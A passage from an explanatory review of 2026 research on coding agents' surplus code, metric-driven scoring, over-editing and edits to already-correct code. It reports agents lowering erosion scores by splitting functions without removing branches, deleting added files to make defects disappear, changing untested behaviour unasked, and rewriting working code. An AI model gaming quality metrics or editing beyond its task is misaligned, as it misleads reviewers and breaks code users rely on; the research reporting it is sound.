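*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four other models, released between August and October 2026, on 35 of the problems. When the models got no reminder about code quality, the erosion scores of their final programs ranged from about 0.43 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to about 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna. High erosion is therefore still common in code from recent models, though it varies widely between them.

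Verbosity scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the scoring software. An earlier version of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* gave Claude Opus 4.6 a verbosity score of 0.318, and the later version gives it 0.438. Both scores apparently come from the same run, since the cost and the share of solved checkpoints are identical. The later scores for older models match the paper's, so comparing the new models with the human average is reasonable if Snorkel AI scored them in the same way. The programming language also affects comparability, because *scb-check*, Orlanski's tool for scoring other codebases, checks languages other than Python only for duplicates.

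Small differences between models mean little. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) points out that the 196 checkpoints come from only 36 problems. Checkpoints within a problem share the same code, so they provide less evidence than 196 independent checkpoints would.

### Is the human baseline fair?

The choice of patterns probably widens the measured gap in verbosity between agents and people. Orlanski and colleagues based their 137 patterns partly on verbose code they observed and complaints on social media, as well as on good practice. If they mostly looked for agents' bad habits, they would have missed wasteful habits more typical of people. This could matter a lot, because most of the redundant lines match a pattern. In the earlier leaderboard, Snorkel AI listed 25% of GPT 5.5's lines as matching a pattern and only 5% as duplicates. Comparing duplicates alone would avoid the problem,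 but the paper's table for human projects gives only the combined score.

The human projects are also a different kind of code. They are maintained, and many have had years of review and cleanup, while the agents' programs are new and unreviewed. The human projects include libraries and web frameworks, whereas the benchmark covers command-line tools and web services. A command-line tool has to handle many commands and options, which may by itself encourage one large function full of branches.

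Age is also a disadvantage for the human projects in one respect, because they have been through far more changes than any program in the benchmark. If repeated extension were enough to degrade a codebase, they should have the higher erosion scores.

Some recent human commits must contain model-written code, which could make the baseline look worse than purely human code. Orlanski and colleagues looked for this effect in 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024. The typical project's verbosity score rose by 0.002 and its erosion score by 0.014, far too little to affect the comparison.

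A better baseline would be programmers who solve the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time, with the same specifications and hidden tests. Orlanski and colleagues had no such group. Their results are good evidence that the agents they tested left code in a worse state than the code in maintained projects, but weaker evidence that a programmer in a hurry would have done better.

### What the scores miss

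Neither score can detect a class that is unnecessary but well written. The long averaging program has no function with a complexity above 6, so its erosion score is 0, the same as the two-line version's. `AverageCalculator` duplicates no code. The patterns might flag a variable such as `total`, which the program uses only once, but they can't show whether the shop needs a second kind of average.

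Adding surplus code can improve both scores. If an agent adds a needless 50-line class to the 100-line file above, and none of the new lines match a pattern or duplicate anything, the verbosity score falls from 30/100 to 30/150, or 0.20. Adding three more small functions like those in the erosion example would lower the erosion score from 0.67 to 0.50, even if the program didn't need them.

A verbosity score doesn't measure how many lines a programmer could delete. One of the patterns it counts is `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. The shorter form is neater but still takes a line. When two passages duplicate each other, the program usually still needs one of them.

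The limit of 10 in the erosion score causes another problem. In the example, the function of complexity 12 has 11 decision points. An agent could split it into two functions with 5 and 6 decision points, which would have complexities of 6 and 7. The erosion score would drop from 0.67 to 0, although the program would still have the same number of branches.

Chapados and colleagues show that this happens in practice. After each change, they sent the agent a list of the functions it had just edited whose complexity was above 6. The erosion scores stayed at or below 0.022 throughout the problems. They recalculated the scores as if every function with only one caller were part of that caller. Three of the four models then kept only 8–18% of their improvement over agents given only a general reminder. The fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, had little erosion to remove after the reminder alone.

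Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from splitting functions, which isn't necessarily bad. The same three models also used 14–21% fewer branches. Chapados and colleagues read 20 of the largest improvements from two of the models and judged that 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts. But a needless helper function can lower the erosion score as much as a sensible one.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and found similar problems with other automated measures. Models that optimise a single measure often make changes that improve its score but don't satisfy a human reviewer. In Kadam's own experiments, sending a code analyser's warnings back to the model reduced the warnings, but a model judge rated the resulting code lower.

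The scores' imperfections would matter less if the scores predicted later problems. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether measurements of the code at one checkpoint correlated with results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with passing the next checkpoint | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost |
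|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Erosion score | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |

Program length predicts both outcomes better than any of the measures designed to detect bad code. This is probably partly because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which are also harder and more expensive. Still, the erosion score is almost unrelated to whether the agent's next change will pass. The score may identify code that people dislike reading, but these results do not show that such code makes the agent fail.

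### Other baselines

For small repairs, researchers can sometimes compare a fix with a known minimal solution. For example, they can introduce one fault into working code, so that undoing it is the smallest fix. Any further change is surplus, and nobody has to decide which patterns look wasteful. This doesn't work for something as large as the code search tool, because nobody knows its shortest good solution. The fewest possible lines would also be a bad target for a program that people have to read.

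Wang and colleagues used human patches as their baseline, which are available for many more tasks. But the programmer who wrote a patch may have known something the model didn't, or may have over-engineered the fix.

Differences between the human's and the model's tasks can also affect the comparison. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares human pull requests with those of five coding agents. Claude Code's additions typically had conditions or loops nested four levels deep, compared with three for humans and the other agents. But Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, so some of the difference in nesting may reflect larger tasks.

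*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how well an agent completes the same follow-up task on top of a human solution and on top of an agent's solution. In one example, both solutions pass the original tests, but the follow-up change works only on the human one. Building on agents' code lowered the success rate more often than building on human code, with gaps of up to 13.1%. This method could detect harm from a badly chosen class that no pattern would match, but it cannot show whether surplus code or some other flaw caused the failure.

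A reviewer can judge directly whether code is needed. When Orlanski read Claude Opus 4.5's version of the search tool, he found a 300-line class that returned each match as a record with four fields. The code that called the class then copied all four fields into a new record to add a fifth. He suggested giving the class the missing information so it could return the complete record. Neither piece of code looks wrong alone, so a reviewer has to understand both to notice the redundancy.

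Reviewers also have preferences. Orlanski showed how he would have organised the search tool himself, but accepted that two other designs would be reasonable. Model judges are cheaper than human reviewers, but Kadam notes that they have a length bias, which is a serious flaw in a judge of excess code.

Reviewers' deletions may be better evidence of redundancy than their ratings of code. Orlanski and colleagues cite research in which reviewers routinely removed redundant or unnecessary methods from agents' code. A deleted method was probably unnecessary if the project keeps working without it and nobody puts it back.

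## Classes, layers and options nobody asked for

A programmer can apply the same check to any class, layer or option: take it out and see what the project loses. Four kinds of element often turn out to be surplus:

- an interface with only one class behind it
- a factory (code that creates objects for the rest of the program) that only ever creates one type
- a configuration option that nobody sets
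- a compatibility layer, which keeps an old name or format working, for callers that do not exist

Some of these are both needless abstraction and speculative generality, such as an interface written for a second class that never arrives.

There is little direct evidence that models write such code more often than people do. More studies have looked at the opposite fault, copying code instead of reusing it, but their results conflict.

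### The deletion test

The long averaging program in the shop example already has an interface with one class behind it, `AverageCalculator`, and an option nobody sets, `decimals`. A model could easily add a factory and a compatibility layer:

```python
class CalculatorFactory:
    def create(self, kind="mean", decimals=None):
        if kind == "mean":
            return MeanCalculator(decimals)
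        raise ValueError("Unknown kind of average")

def average(values):
    return CalculatorFactory().create().calculate(values)

def get_average(values):  # Kept for older callers
    return average(values)
```

The shop calls only `average`. The deletion test is to ask, for each of the other elements, which stated requirement would fail without it.

Nothing calls `get_average`, so it can be removed. Nobody requested rounding, so `decimals` can be removed too, along with the lines that use it. The factory is unnecessary because `average` can create a `MeanCalculator` itself, and `MeanCalculator` doesn't need to inherit from `AverageCalculator`. `MeanCalculator` now has one working method and stores no data, so a plain function can replace it. That leaves the two-line `average`, plus the type checks and the error handler.

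The test for surplus code has to be whether the requirements call for it. Checking whether the program still runs without it gives the wrong answer, because other code may use it. Deleting only the factory breaks `average`, and deleting only `MeanCalculator` breaks the factory.

A request may not mention every requirement. A framework may accept only classes, or a team may have agreed to put an interface in front of every outside service. A published library may also have callers whose code the team can't search. If an earlier release had offered `get_average`, removing it could break other people's programs. In the shop example the function is new, so it has no older callers.

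*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports an automated version of this test. The researchers examined 6,724 agent patches that had solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Using a strengthened set of tests, they classed 2,717 of the patches' 15,191 units of code, or 18%, as unneeded. That figure covers surplus edits of every kind, so it does not show how many were needless abstractions. Tests can miss behaviour that a project needs, so some needed code may be classed as unneeded. A check that removes one unit at a time can also keep needless code, such as the shop's factory, because `average` calls it.

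### Why developers revert and reject agents' changes

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, studied 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and sorted 500 commits that undid earlier changes by cause. The largest category was "unintended side effects and overengineering", at 22.33%. Incorrect behaviour came next at 22.13%, followed by code quality issues at 17.71% and problems with dependencies (outside libraries a program relies on) at 12.47%.

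The revert data is weak evidence about over-engineering because the top category combines two different faults. A change can break something elsewhere without containing any surplus classes. The category also leads incorrect behaviour by only about one commit, and only 2.66% of the pull requests contained a revert.

Comparisons with human code do not show that developers generally revert agents' work more often. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, 11.5% of merged human pull requests were followed by a revert within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents' rates did not differ clearly from the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports revert rates of 1.1% for Claude Code's commits and 1.6% for human commits.

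The human rates in these two studies differ widely, partly because the first study counts any revert that touches the pull request's most-changed file, even if it undoes someone else's work. Neither rate is a good measure of over-engineering, because developers have little reason to revert unnecessary code that works.

Reviewers can object to needless complexity before code is merged, but they rarely give it as the main reason for a rejection. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and assigned each a single main reason. Only one of the 545 agent rejections, of a GitHub Copilot pull request, was mainly because the solution was "more complex than warranted", and none of the human ones were. Poor design choices were the main reason for 5.5% of the human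 rejections and 0.9% of the agent ones. Excessive size was the main reason for eight rejections, all of agent pull requests.

These counts probably miss many objections. Reviewers gave no feedback on 69% of the rejected agent pull requests and 62% of the human ones. Each of the others was counted under only one reason, even if it had both a bug and unnecessary classes.

Other studies also find few rejections for surplus code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 24 of 600 rejected agent pull requests (4%) as unwanted features, a category that covers both excessive or unnecessary changes and features that do not fit the project's goals. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), the most common reason among 326 unmerged bug fixes was that another pull request had already solved the problem (72 cases), followed by failing tests (59).

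*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a Claude Code pull request that reviewers rejected because the project's existing themes could do the same job with less complexity.

### Methods that disappear during review

A reviewer who dislikes one class does not have to reject the whole pull request. They can ask for its removal and merge the rest, which leaves no trace in studies of rejections. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, looked for these deletions in 1,664 merged Python pull requests from coding agents. (A method is a function that belongs to a class, but the study uses the word for all functions.)

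Agents had added 12,343 methods when they opened the pull requests, and 323 of these (2.6%) were deleted before the merge. But three-quarters of the pull requests were merged without any revision. In the rest, 9.9% of the new methods were deleted. The deleted methods tended to be longer than the ones that survived, and to have longer names.

Deletion does not prove that a method was needless. The requirements may have changed, or a developer may have moved the work into existing code. A needless method also survives if nobody looks closely. The study doesn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether agents add more disposable methods.

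Surplus code is hard to recognise from the code alone. Watanabe and colleagues gave GPT-4o each method's source code and asked whether the method would survive review. The model caught only 2.6% of the deleted ones. It praised one deleted method for having clear names and type hints and for leaving its input unaltered. GPT-4o saw none of the surrounding project, so it could judge how well a method was written but not whether the project needed it.

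The researchers' prediction model used features such as a method's length and the number of words in its name. It caught 82.5% of the deleted methods, but only about one in twenty of the methods it flagged had been deleted. Needless methods may be longer on average, but most long methods are not deleted.

Agents also delete some of their own additions. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) proposes counting every code element that an agent adds and then removes during the same run, on the grounds that "the addition was never needed". But an agent may need temporary code to find a bug and rightly delete it afterwards. The count also misses `AverageCalculator` and every other needless class that stays in the program.

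### Do model-written classes look different?

If developers were merging many extra layers from models, measuring classes might reveal it. Mao and colleagues compared model-written classes with human ones from the same repositories. Among other things, they measured inheritance depth, the number of levels of classes above a given class. `MeanCalculator` is one level deeper than it needs to be because it inherits from `AverageCalculator`.

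The human-written and model-written classes differed only slightly. In C++, the human classes had deeper inheritance, by 0.22 standard deviations. In Java, no class measure differed significantly. In Python, the model-written classes had deeper inheritance, while the human ones were more complex and more dependent on other classes. None of the Python differences exceeded 0.13 standard deviations.

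These results are evidence against the idea that code accepted from models is full of deep class hierarchies. They do not show whether the classes were necessary, and developers may have removed layers from the models' first suggestions.

None of the studies cited here checks each interface, factory and option in a program against the project's requirements. The claim that models overuse design patterns (standard arrangements of classes, such as the factory) is therefore based on individual cases and broader counts of surplus code.

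### Copying instead of reusing

Agents also write too few shared functions and often ignore existing ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, built 75 series of five programming tasks in established Python libraries. Each task required new functions that could build on code from the library or from the agent's earlier tasks. The task descriptions did not name the library functions worth reusing, but from the second task on they listed the agent's own earlier functions and encouraged it to use them.

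The researchers tested four models, each with two agent tools. The table shows the results for one of the tools, OpenCode. A function counts as rewritten if the agent does not call it but calls at least 80% of the non-built-in functions the original function relies on.

| Model | Library functions reused | Own functions reused | Series with a rewritten function, first task | Series with a rewritten function, by fifth task |
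|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 76% | 86% | 9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62% | 67% | 11% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56% | 74% | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 51% | 68% | 21% | 69% |

Across both tools, the share of series with a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. That share would rise even if agents didn't change their behavior, because a series stays in the count after one rewrite. But agents' reuse of their own functions also fell, from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth.

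Agents opened the code of nearly all of their own earlier functions during each task but still failed to call many of them. With Qwen3.7-plus, including the full source code of the earlier work in the request left reuse at 29%, about the same as giving no information. A short list of the available functions raised it to 68%, though the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not.

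The benchmark measures reuse against one reference solution, which another model wrote specifically to build on existing functions. An agent that found a different but equally good solution would lose points. The study also had no human comparison group, so it shows that agents miss opportunities for reuse but not that people would miss fewer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compare agents with people, but they measured redundancy in only one project, crewAI. For each of 617 pull requests, they used a model to measure how similar each new function was to the project's existing functions, and kept the highest score. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Part of this gap could come from how many functions each pull request added, since more functions mean more chances of a close match.

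GitClear reports a similar trend, though it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools that measure programmers' work. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear and its partner GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. They found that duplicated blocks of five or more lines had risen by 81% compared with the period before AI tools, and that new code contained 35% fewer calls to other functions.

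The 70% fall in reuse that LeadDev reported refers to moved code. GitClear treats moving code as a sign of reuse because programmers often move a function when they want to share it. The number of calls is a more direct measure, and it fell half as much. The figures cover all code, and only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. They show that habits changed while AI tools spread, but they don't identify which code came from a model.

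Mao and colleagues compared human and model-written code directly and found more duplication in the human code. In their sample, 27.6% of the lines in human files were duplicates, compared with 14.3% in model-written files. Nearly all of the difference came from copies in separate files. The difference remained when they kept only one human match for each model-written sample.

The conflict may arise because people and models repeat code differently. People often copy and paste, while Huang and colleagues expect models to write the same logic again in different code. Mao and colleagues used a tool that looks for copied passages, so it would miss much of that repetition. The tool also seems to have compared only the sampled files with each other, in which case it would miss a model-written function that repeats code elsewhere in the project.

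The type of tool probably matters too. Most of the model-written code studied by Mao and colleagues came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers decided where to put it. Ma and colleagues tested agents that worked through a series of tasks on their own. The evidence that agents duplicate code is therefore fairly strong, but it does not cover all model-written code.

### Too many abstractions and too few

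An agent can over-engineer and duplicate code in the same codebase. The one Doernenburg used for his GitLab feature proposed an unneeded cache. It also ignored the application's existing functions for building URLs and repeated their logic in several places.

In the shop, the same combination might look like this:

```python
def product_page_rating(ratings):
    stars = [r.stars for r in ratings if not r.author.banned]
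    return CalculatorFactory().create().calculate(stars)

def newsletter_rating(ratings):
    stars = [r.stars for r in ratings if not r.author.banned]
    return CalculatorFactory().create().calculate(stars)
```

The factory and the interface allow for other kinds of average, which nobody wants. The rule that excludes banned accounts already appears in two places but has no function of its own. If the shop also decides to exclude its employees' ratings, a programmer has to find and change both copies.

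Needless abstraction and duplication can occur together because both add new code. An agent can invent a factory without knowing anything about the rest of the program. But to share the rule about banned accounts between two pages, it has to notice the first copy, decide that both pages should always follow the same rule, and edit working code. Agents also avoid this work when they keep adding branches to one large function, which raises structural erosion.

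A project with ten needless classes and ten missing helpers could have an ordinary number of classes and functions, so averages can hide both problems. The deletion test finds only the needless classes, so to find the missing helpers, a reviewer has to ask how many places in the code would need to change if a rule changed.

### Hard cases

**An interface or option that exists for testing.** Suppose the shop loads its ratings from a database:

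```python
def product_rating(product_id, load=load_from_database):
    return average(load(product_id))
```

The shop never sets `load`, but a test can set it to a function that returns a fixed list, so the test runs without a database. If the team requires that, `load` passes the deletion test. In a language such as Java, a programmer might write an interface for the same purpose, with one class for the real database and another for the tests.

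However, a test does not justify every piece of code it uses. If the only caller of `get_average` is a test that checks `get_average`, the project can delete both. Testing does not justify `AverageCalculator` either, because a test can call the two-line `average` directly.

Doernenburg's application had an option of this kind that the project used. His existing code let a tester replace the server's address, but the agent duplicated that code instead of calling it, and some of the copies left the option out.

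An extension point that nothing uses yet may serve a later request. While building the GitLab feature, Doernenburg told the agent not to worry about authentication yet. The agent still added a variable for an access token, which nothing set. Deleting it then would have broken nothing. But he already planned to let users sign in, so the variable served a stated need, and the only question was when to add it.

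The `decimals` option is different because nobody had mentioned rounding. The option would be useful if the shop asked for rounded ratings a month later, but the model had no evidence that it would. A model that usually guessed correctly might still be worth trusting with such decisions. To find out, researchers would have to count both the used and the unused options. SlopCodeBench would suit such a count because its later requirements are fixed in advance, but none of the studies cited here reports one.

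The shop's `average` function repeats `mean`, which Python already provides in its `statistics` module. It still passes the deletion test, since the product page needs an average from somewhere. A reviewer therefore also has to ask whether something already available does the job. If so, the surplus code is duplication rather than needless abstraction.

Unneeded code hardly matters if it is one line of arithmetic, but it matters more if an agent writes 200 lines to read dates in several formats when the project already uses a library that does this. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, complains in a LeadDev article that "every time you want something, AI creates a new package for it".

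If the project does not use such a library yet, importing one adds work, since somebody has to keep it up to date and check that it is safe. Dependency problems caused about one in eight of the reverts that Oukay and colleagues classified. A short function can be better when the shop needs to read only one date format.

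## Changing more code than the task requires

Over-editing, or changing more existing code than a request requires, is a separate fault from writing too much new code. An over-edited program may be no longer than it was before. Suppose a version of the shop's averaging function multiplies where it should divide:

```python
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    count = len(values)
    return total * count
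```

The repair is one character. A model might instead return this:

```python
def average(values):
    rating_sum = sum(values)
    rating_count = len(values)
    return rating_sum / rating_count
```

The new version works and has the same number of lines, and its names are arguably better. But every line of the body has changed, so a reviewer has to read all three to find the fix.

An over-edit can also make a program shorter. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests and asked agents to fix any problems while keeping the change minimal. In 44 of 125 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the defects by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, or by undoing a rename that was the purpose of the pull request. Wynter's company sells a tool that warns agents about such deletions.

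### Bugs with a known repair

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing by breaking code that worked. They took 400 Python problems with reference solutions and tests from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting a list index by one, and kept the problem only if the changed code failed its tests. Reversing these changes gives a known minimal repair. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

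Each model received the problem description and the broken function, followed by "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" may have encouraged some additions, since it suggests that part of the function is missing.

The main measure uses *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count it in tokens, leaving out comments and formatting, and divide by the number of tokens in the longer of the two function bodies. If *C* is the corrupted code, *G* the reference repair and *M* the model's repair, then

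excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

In the averaging example, all three bodies have 16 tokens. The reference repair replaces one of them, so *d*(*G*, *C*) is 1/16. The model's repair replaces the operator and two variable names that each occur twice, for a total of five tokens. Its distance is 5/16, so the excess is 4/16, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the model's edit was as small as the reference repair.

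Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195. For a function of 102 tokens, the median length in the benchmark, this is about 20 changed tokens beyond the repair if the function stays the same length. The table shows some results for models with reasoning turned on. The last column shows how much cognitive complexity the model's repair added compared with the reference. This score rises with branches and nesting.

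| Model | Bugs fixed | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

The two edit measures cover only repairs that passed the tests. The models that fixed the most bugs also made some of the smallest edits, so reliable repair does not require large rewrites. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced excess edits for most of them.

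In one example, a function had an off-by-one error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests.

To see what large edits contain, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. In categories that could overlap, about 64% of the repairs added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% rewrote how the function processed its data, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, and 24% added features such as extra plotting. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that recorded processor use but also changed its output from one record per line to a single array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the records line by line could stop working.

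Excess edit distance matches human judgement well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In 95% of the decided cases, most of them found the repair with the lower excess easier to review, and in 97% they considered it more faithful to the original. Added cognitive complexity matched their judgement only about 70% of the time.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also uses injected bugs, including longer ones and some in real repositories, and instructs models to make minimal edits. On these harder bugs, GPT-5.5 passed the tests 84% of the time, but only about 61% of its edits were necessary by the benchmark's measure. Claude Opus 4.7 passed less often (76%) but edited more precisely (78%).

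### Unneeded edits in real repositories

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' fixes for the same SWE-bench Verified issues. In the median system, successful patches contained more than twice as many changes as the developers' patches. The difference in size alone doesn't show whether the extra changes were needed.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* applies the deletion test to each part of a patch. The researchers undid one block of adjacent changed lines at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if a test failed without it.

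They illustrate the method with a function, `parse_date`, that should return nothing for an empty text but raises an exception. A hypothetical agent fixes this but also adds a type check, renames a variable and leaves in a debug logging line. Only undoing the fix makes a test fail, so only one of the four changed blocks is needed.

The study covers 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all working in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Most of the patches fix issues from SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 solve problems from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

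On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% in documentation. In code alone, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer (0.86 times as many). On DeepSWE, where the tasks mostly add features, 58% of the extra edits were in code.

Whether the agents' code contained more unneeded code than the developers' depends on the rule used to decide what is needed. The table gives the average share of needed code blocks per patch on SWE-bench Verified under three such rules.

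| A block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The second and third rules account for behaviour that the tests miss. For each block that the tests did not require, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that ran the changed code. The researchers compared the scripts' results across three versions of the code: one with the block, one without it, and one with the developer's patch.

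Agents do worse than developers under the second rule, but that rule favours developers. A developer's block always matches the developer's own behaviour, so it counts as needed whenever it has a visible effect. An agent's block counts only if it produces an effect that the developer also chose. The third rule applies equally to both, but it counts any unrequested change as needed. These results do not establish that agents over-edit code more than developers do.

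The results show that many agents change behaviour without being asked. Scripts checked 3,559 blocks of agent-written code that the tests did not require. For 45% of them, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch *without* the block. For 35%, it behaved like the patch with the block, so the code was probably useful but untested. Another 11% had no visible effect.

Under the second rule, 18% of all code blocks are unneeded, but the average share per patch is only 7.5%. The average is lower because more than half of the patches contain a single block, which always counts as needed since removing it would undo the whole fix.

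The models differ considerably in how much code they leave that the tests do not require. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

### When agents write the unneeded code

Very little of the surplus code is left over from ideas that agents tried while looking for a bug, although the researchers expected this to explain much of it. They traced each of 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step that last changed it. Agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of the fix itself and 11% while revising it. Only 154 blocks (4%) came from steps in which the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing an idea.

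Another language model assigned most of these labels, and a second model agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 4% and 83% is too large for this to matter much. Most of the unneeded code was already present when the agent's own tests first passed, so later polishing cannot be the main source.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may over-edit because a small bug can make the surrounding code seem unreliable. For example, an incorrect slice (a selection of consecutive items from a list) can look like a sign that the function needs more checks. Models repaired 87% of these bugs, a higher rate than for the other bug types most associated with over-editing, but also made the largest excess edits when fixing them. Training may also contribute, since *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports that over-editing increased when a model was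 rewarded only for correct repairs.

### Leaving correct code alone

When code is already correct, an agent should leave it unchanged. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested whether agents recognise this. They built a benchmark, FixedBench, by applying the developers' fixes to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug reports. Agents could add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to executable code counted as a failure.

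The five models tested made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the code in 35% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 39.5%, even though the latest entry in the project's history showed that the bug had already been fixed. When the project also contained a test for the repaired bug, their rates were still 27% and 30%.

Gloaguen and colleagues used a model to label what Sonnet did in each run. Among the runs that ended in needless edits, 87% included a fix for a similar problem instead of the reported one, and 47% included an edit with no effect. In about a quarter of these runs, the agent said the bug was already fixed but still submitted changes. The model's labels agreed only moderately well with human labels, especially on whether an edit had an effect.

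An agent may make unnecessary changes because it assumes that the user expects the code to change. When Sonnet was told to reproduce the bug before fixing it, it found more often that the bug was gone, but edited the code about as often as before. When it was also told to make no changes if the bug was absent, the rate of needless edits fell to 19.5%.

Agents can also leave code unchanged when it needs work. In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues left a weaker model's failed fix in the code, so the code still needed work. Sonnet made no meaningful change in 71% of these 150 tasks, compared with 65% of the tasks where the code was already correct. The comparison is rough, because the tasks the weaker model failed were probably harder. Still, whether Sonnet edited the code seems to have depended little on whether the code needed it.

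*SWE-Residual* (2026) also reports the opposite error, in which agents change too little code. Agents that took over unfinished work often treated it as setting the scope of the task. In 7% to 15% of runs, they changed the files that the earlier agent had missed, compared with 40% to 48% when they started from the original code.

Newer models still edit correct code. Wynter gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 five pull requests without defects and asked them to fix any problems. They usually edited the code anyway, though the sample was very small. Mistaken complaints can also lead agents to edit correct code. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of such complaints, sometimes breaking working code.

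### Can a wider edit be better?

A programmer fixing one bug may notice another nearby, and a patch that fixes both can be better than the smallest patch that fixes only the first. If models often do this, some of the changes counted as over-editing are useful.

Zhu and colleagues' main measure counts such improvements as excess edits. If a model replaced a faulty loop for finding the highest rating with `max(ratings)`, it would get a high excess score even though the new code is shorter and clearer. To see how often large edits were justified, one person inspected 100 working repairs with high excess scores. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative ways to fix the bug, and 4 were unclear. So the score sometimes penalises a justified repair, but most high scores reflect over-editing.

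Models seem to rarely fix additional bugs in this kind of test. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* inspected patches that passed the tests but changed too much, and found that only 1.9% had low scores because they fixed bugs the reference solution had missed. However, benchmark solutions are short and have passed their tests, so they may contain fewer hidden bugs than ordinary projects.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* does not count a different but valid fix against agents. To check whether the agents' added tests were useful, the researchers injected 1,962 small bugs into the patched code. The tests caught 68% of them, including 23% of those that the benchmark's own tests missed. The added tests, which are a large part of what makes agents' patches longer, therefore have some value. The study counts unrequested behaviour as unneeded even if it is an improvement, but no human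 reviewers judged the blocks of code classified this way.

FixedBench is the strictest of the three main studies because it counts any change to executable code as a failure. Some of Sonnet's fixes for similar problems may have repaired real faults, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not assess this.

An agent can leave even a real improvement out of the patch. If it finds a second bug, it can report it or propose a separate pull request, so that a reviewer can accept the requested fix without approving the other change. This matters because wide edits can break working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match outdated project instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

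The smallest patch is not always the right one, however. If the shop's rule about banned accounts is wrong, correcting only the product page's copy of the rule changes less code, but the newsletter will still show the wrong rating.

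## Checks and fallbacks for improbable cases

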